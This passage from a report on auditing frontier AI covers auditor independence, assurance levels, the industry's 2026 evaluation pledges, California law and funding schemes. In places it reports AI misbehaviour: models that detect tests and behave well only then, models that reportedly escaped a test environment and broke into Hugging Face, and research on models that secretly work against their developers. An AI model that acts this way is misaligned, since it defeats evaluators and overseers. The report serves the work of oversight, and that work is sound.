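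A laboratory has further reasons to refuse to join. A signed list of its training data could help a publisher that sues it over copyright. Rivals might also learn which data suppliers the laboratory values. A laboratory that joined alone would bear these risks while its competitors disclosed nothing.

Still, some laboratories might join voluntarily. Records protect a laboratory when a contractor trains a model for it and skips steps to save money. They also help a laboratory show, in a dispute with a publisher, that it has not used the publisher's texts. Insurers might offer better terms for well-documented models, and buyers in medicine or law might pay more for them.

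Large customers can also demand records. Friedman and Leiserson would first require suppliers to know what is in their products and to answer questions about it, but not yet to share a full inventory. They cite the payment-card industry's security standard, which requires companies to keep an inventory of their software components. A European customer could, for example, ask for an assurance that a model's training data came from countries with data protection laws, without seeing the data. A supplier that lied would face penalties under laws on false claims and breach of contract.

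Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that this relies on suppliers' own statements and that vague requirements would give them little reason to collect good data. But demanding a full inventory before anyone has agreed on its contents would produce many incompatible versions, and suppliers might then oppose the idea. They recommend developing a common minimum while the first contracts are in force, with a fixed timetable for requiring full inventories. Ordinary software offers a somewhat encouraging precedent. After the industry and its customers agreed on the minimum contents of an inventory, more than 24 commercial and open-source tools were signed up for a US government showcase in 2024. Friedman and Leiserson add that some large contractors say they already keep AI inventories internally, partly because they expect the government to ask for them.

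## Who does the checking, and what makes them credible

If every company in Heron's chain kept its records and every hash matched, Dana would know which data and code produced the model, and that it answered 610 of Tern's 1,000 questions correctly. But somebody chose those questions, decided that 61% was good enough, and left out other tests. Hashes and proofs can't show whether those choices were sound, so Dana also needs a reason to trust the people who made them.

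### What remains a matter of judgement

Whoever sets the scope of an audit can influence its result. If Marlow hires Tern to test how well Heron writes code but not whether it can help a hacker, Tern's report can be accurate and still mislead. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors choose their own methods and criteria, and widen the inquiry when they find something unexpected. It also recommends that they examine the whole company, because a model can do harm before its release, while only staff are using it.

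A test may also fail to measure what people think it measures. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, who finds it very difficult to be sure that results reveal much beyond a test's specific settings. Models are also getting better at detecting when they are being tested. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models that believe nobody is watching as a result. An enclave would sign a model's score even if the model had behaved well only because it detected the test.

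Auditors must also decide what to publish, because a detailed finding about weapons could help a criminal and one about training methods could help a rival. But readers can't judge whether an omission was justified without seeing what the auditor left out.

### What an auditor needs

An auditor who owns shares in Marlow gains if Heron passes. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding equity in the companies they audit and require a cooling-off period for people who move between auditors and those companies. Payment should not depend on the findings, and no single client should supply too much of an auditor's income. Other professions set that limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees, but this may be hard to copy in an industry with so few large developers.

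Adequate access includes enough time to test the model. Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard according to which an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio got four and had to narrow its assessment.

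Competent auditors are scarce. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff for this work. The shortage leads to shortcuts, as it did after OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two of them from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they spent six days on site and had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. The researchers acknowledged in their report that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

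An auditor also has to answer for mistakes, but needs some legal protection. If Marlow could sue a small auditor over an honest but damaging report, the auditor might refuse to examine the riskiest models. Brundage and colleagues propose protecting auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice, as long as either the developer or the auditor remains liable. They cite research finding that financial audits improved once lead auditors had to sign their findings. The digital signature on Tern's record commits only Tern as an organisation, so a named person should sign as well.

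### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* accompanied the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, formerly headed policy research at OpenAI and was the first author of the 2020 report on verifiable claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

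| Level | Length | What the auditor gets | What can still escape | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, some documents, written statements about training | undisclosed runs, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | months | partial access to model internals, samples of logs and training data, records of computing power, staff interviews | undisclosed runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
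| AAL-3, high | several years | all models and training data, cryptographic records of computing power, authority to examine anything | collusion, tampered monitoring or hardware | several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | continuous | tamper-evident logs, inspection of chips, unannounced visits, several independent teams | entirely new ways of cheating | several million dollars a year |

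Audits below AAL-3 can catch carelessness but usually not fraud. If Marlow secretly trained Heron on a well-known test, an AAL-1 auditor would probably repeat Marlow's account of the training data, and an AAL-2 auditor would find the extra data only if a sample happened to include it.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all advanced models and, in the near term, AAL-2 for the leading companies. In January they thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon. Those dates look optimistic because both levels rely on the kinds of tools described in earlier sections, and the zero-knowledge scheme for large training runs will not have a deployable proof of concept until mid-2029, by its designers' estimate.

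An audit also goes out of date whenever the company changes the model, so Brundage and colleagues want certificates that lapse when their assumptions no longer hold. Including the hash of Heron's weights in Tern's certificate would partly automate this, because changed weights would no longer match the hash.

### The pledges of autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay that called for slower AI development and promised to embed outside evaluators in the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same, with "employee-like access". Six days later Anthropic named its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that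 nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. It pays Accenture directly for the work, and NPR points out that Accenture also has a business relationship with the company to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. Neither company addressed the potential conflict of interest in its press releases.

OpenAI published its own principles for assessors on 22 September. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles give the company time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. That is normal practice for security flaws, but it also gives the company some control over when bad news comes out.

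On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a one-page accord at the White House. Their pledges included working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

The first public dispute came in October, when CNBC (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees. The company said they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. The public evidence does not settle why they were dismissed, but the dismissals may discourage others regardless. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones.

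Anthropic went furthest towards the original promise. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic may remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of model architecture. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Only METR has this status. SecureBio, in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, needs the company's permission to publish.

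In an earlier review, begun in August under different terms, METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It published its findings on 5 November, concluding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he conceded that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. The reason given was that the details were commercially sensitive and would show rivals how to go faster.

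METR similarly says of its own report that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal, according to a German translation of the summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. A commitment to the unredacted report would let a regulator who later obtained the report confirm that nobody had altered it. The commitment would not help today's readers decide whether METR had interpreted the evidence correctly.

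OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table sets them beside METR's work at Anthropic.

| Assessor | Company | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | risks, incidents and safety practices | redactions in agreed categories |
| METR | OpenAI | misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | narrower than METR's own proposal |
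| Apollo Research | OpenAI | whether models could secretly work against their developers | restrictions on publishing what staff tell it |
| Transluce | OpenAI | quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | what happens inside models during training | findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's terms, quoted at length in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are the most detailed. Six people will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. This protects OpenAI against rumours, but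 it can also reduce a whistleblower's account to a note that the company would not confirm something.

Critics see the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. thezvi adds that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, emphasises that the company can choose which staff the assessors meet. OpenAI replies that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

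These objections are fair criticism of the claim of "employee-like access", which the terms do not provide. The four assessments could still find serious faults, because Apollo and METR will see unreleased models and training records that outsiders have rarely examined.

### What the law requires

California has the first American law on who may audit AI. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes the two bills that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. From 2029, AB 1405 allows only registered auditors to offer audits of whether a company's controls meet state law. An auditor may not review its own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months. It must keep its reports for at least ten years. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier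 of Independent Verification Organisations, which must demonstrate their expertise to the state.

Neither law requires developers to commission an audit. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed amendments in August that made this explicit and removed a proposed state standards commission, though it still considered the framework premature. The one incentive for companies is that if somebody sues Marlow over harm that Heron caused, a court can treat an audit under SB 813 as relevant, though not conclusive. Mondaq notes that it is unclear exactly what this means. If courts gave much weight to shallow audits, the law could protect careless companies.

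California's SB 1119 requires operators of companion chatbots to get independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress in July 2026. The bill includes a proposal from the non-profit Fathom for the government to license independent organisations to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. OpenAI supports that provision.

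European rules come closer to requiring outside tests of the largest models. NPR describes external evaluation under the AI Act as a recommendation. The accompanying Code of Practice for general-purpose models goes further by committing its signatories to independent external evaluations. Signing is voluntary, and the commitment depends on finding qualified assessors. Brundage and colleagues noted in January that Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed, and warned that the shortage of assessors may limit what the Code achieves.

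### Who pays the auditor

Financial auditors have long faced the same conflict of interest, since the company they inspect usually chooses and pays them. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) describe the case of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was earning millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. The paper also cites research which found that such incentives systematically push auditors towards conclusions that suit management, even without outright fraud.

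The United States responded to Enron and similar scandals by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets standards and inspects auditors' work. AI has no equivalent, and its auditors are in a weaker position than financial auditors. A listed company must have its accounts audited, so an auditor who upsets one client can expect to find others. AI developers mostly choose whether to let outsiders evaluate their models, and an evaluator who publishes a harsh report may lose access to the next one.

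Refusing the developers' money removes only part of this pressure. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face review, and in August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions for all of 2024. But METR discloses that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Donations can raise questions too. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI's funders include employees of leading AI companies and a company that insures AI risks.

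Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, perhaps 0.05% of what they invest in general-purpose AI. For companies with capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion, this would come to about $10 million to $50 million each. The fund, run by an independent non-profit, would choose and pay the assessors and rotate them after a set period. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, $10 million would buy at most ten AAL-2 audits. The fund would remove developers' power to reward a friendly auditor, but it would not oblige them to give assessors access. Developers could also stop contributing unless the law required them to continue.

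An insurer or a regulator could also choose the auditor. Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they have good reason to want an accurate report. Brundage and colleagues consider both options promising but recommend neither yet, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. Anthropic thinks evaluators' funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

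Several auditors could check the same company, which would help as long as at least one of them is honest and competent, much as in the schemes for settling disputes over a replay. But auditors all trained at the same few laboratories may share blind spots.

A public log would deal with a different abuse, in which a company commissions three audits and publishes only the most favourable one. Brundage and colleagues suggest a public tracker of each company's policies, lead auditor and latest conclusions. The tracker would be more useful if auditors had to register every audit before starting it, as Liu and Sharma require for training runs. Anyone could then see when an audit had begun but never produced a report.

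### Whether proofs could replace auditors

The case for replacing auditors with technical verification starts with conflicts of interest, since employees can fear for their jobs and evaluators can fear losing access. Anyone can check a published zero-knowledge proof, and Brundage and colleagues point out that this would avoid the need for an independent auditor or a trusted third party. Rival states that would never accept each other's inspectors might accept such a proof. The proof would also ease the problem that redaction caused for METR's report on Anthropic.

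The opposing case is that a proof covers only a statement that somebody wrote down in advance. Brundage and colleagues give the examples of an employee who switches off a safety feature or carries a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. These small acts have large consequences, but a proof about the training run would still pass verification. A proof also could not show whether managers ignored a warning from their own staff. Von Arx argues that interviews matter because employees point out things that outside researchers have missed.

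Technical verification also depends on institutions, such as chip makers and the developers of checking programs, and some of them have commercial interests.

Verification reduces what people have to take on trust. With a full proof of training, Dana would no longer need Marlow's word that the list of training data was complete, but she would still need Tern's judgement about which questions to ask. Auditors would benefit too, because they could spend less of their few days on site establishing basic facts.

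A shared technical layer would also make the auditors easier to check. Brundage and colleagues want an oversight body to be able to assign a second auditor to repeat an audit with the same access. If the company had committed to its logs and checkpoints at the start, the second auditor could confirm that both had worked from the same evidence, and any remaining disagreement would be about how to interpret it.
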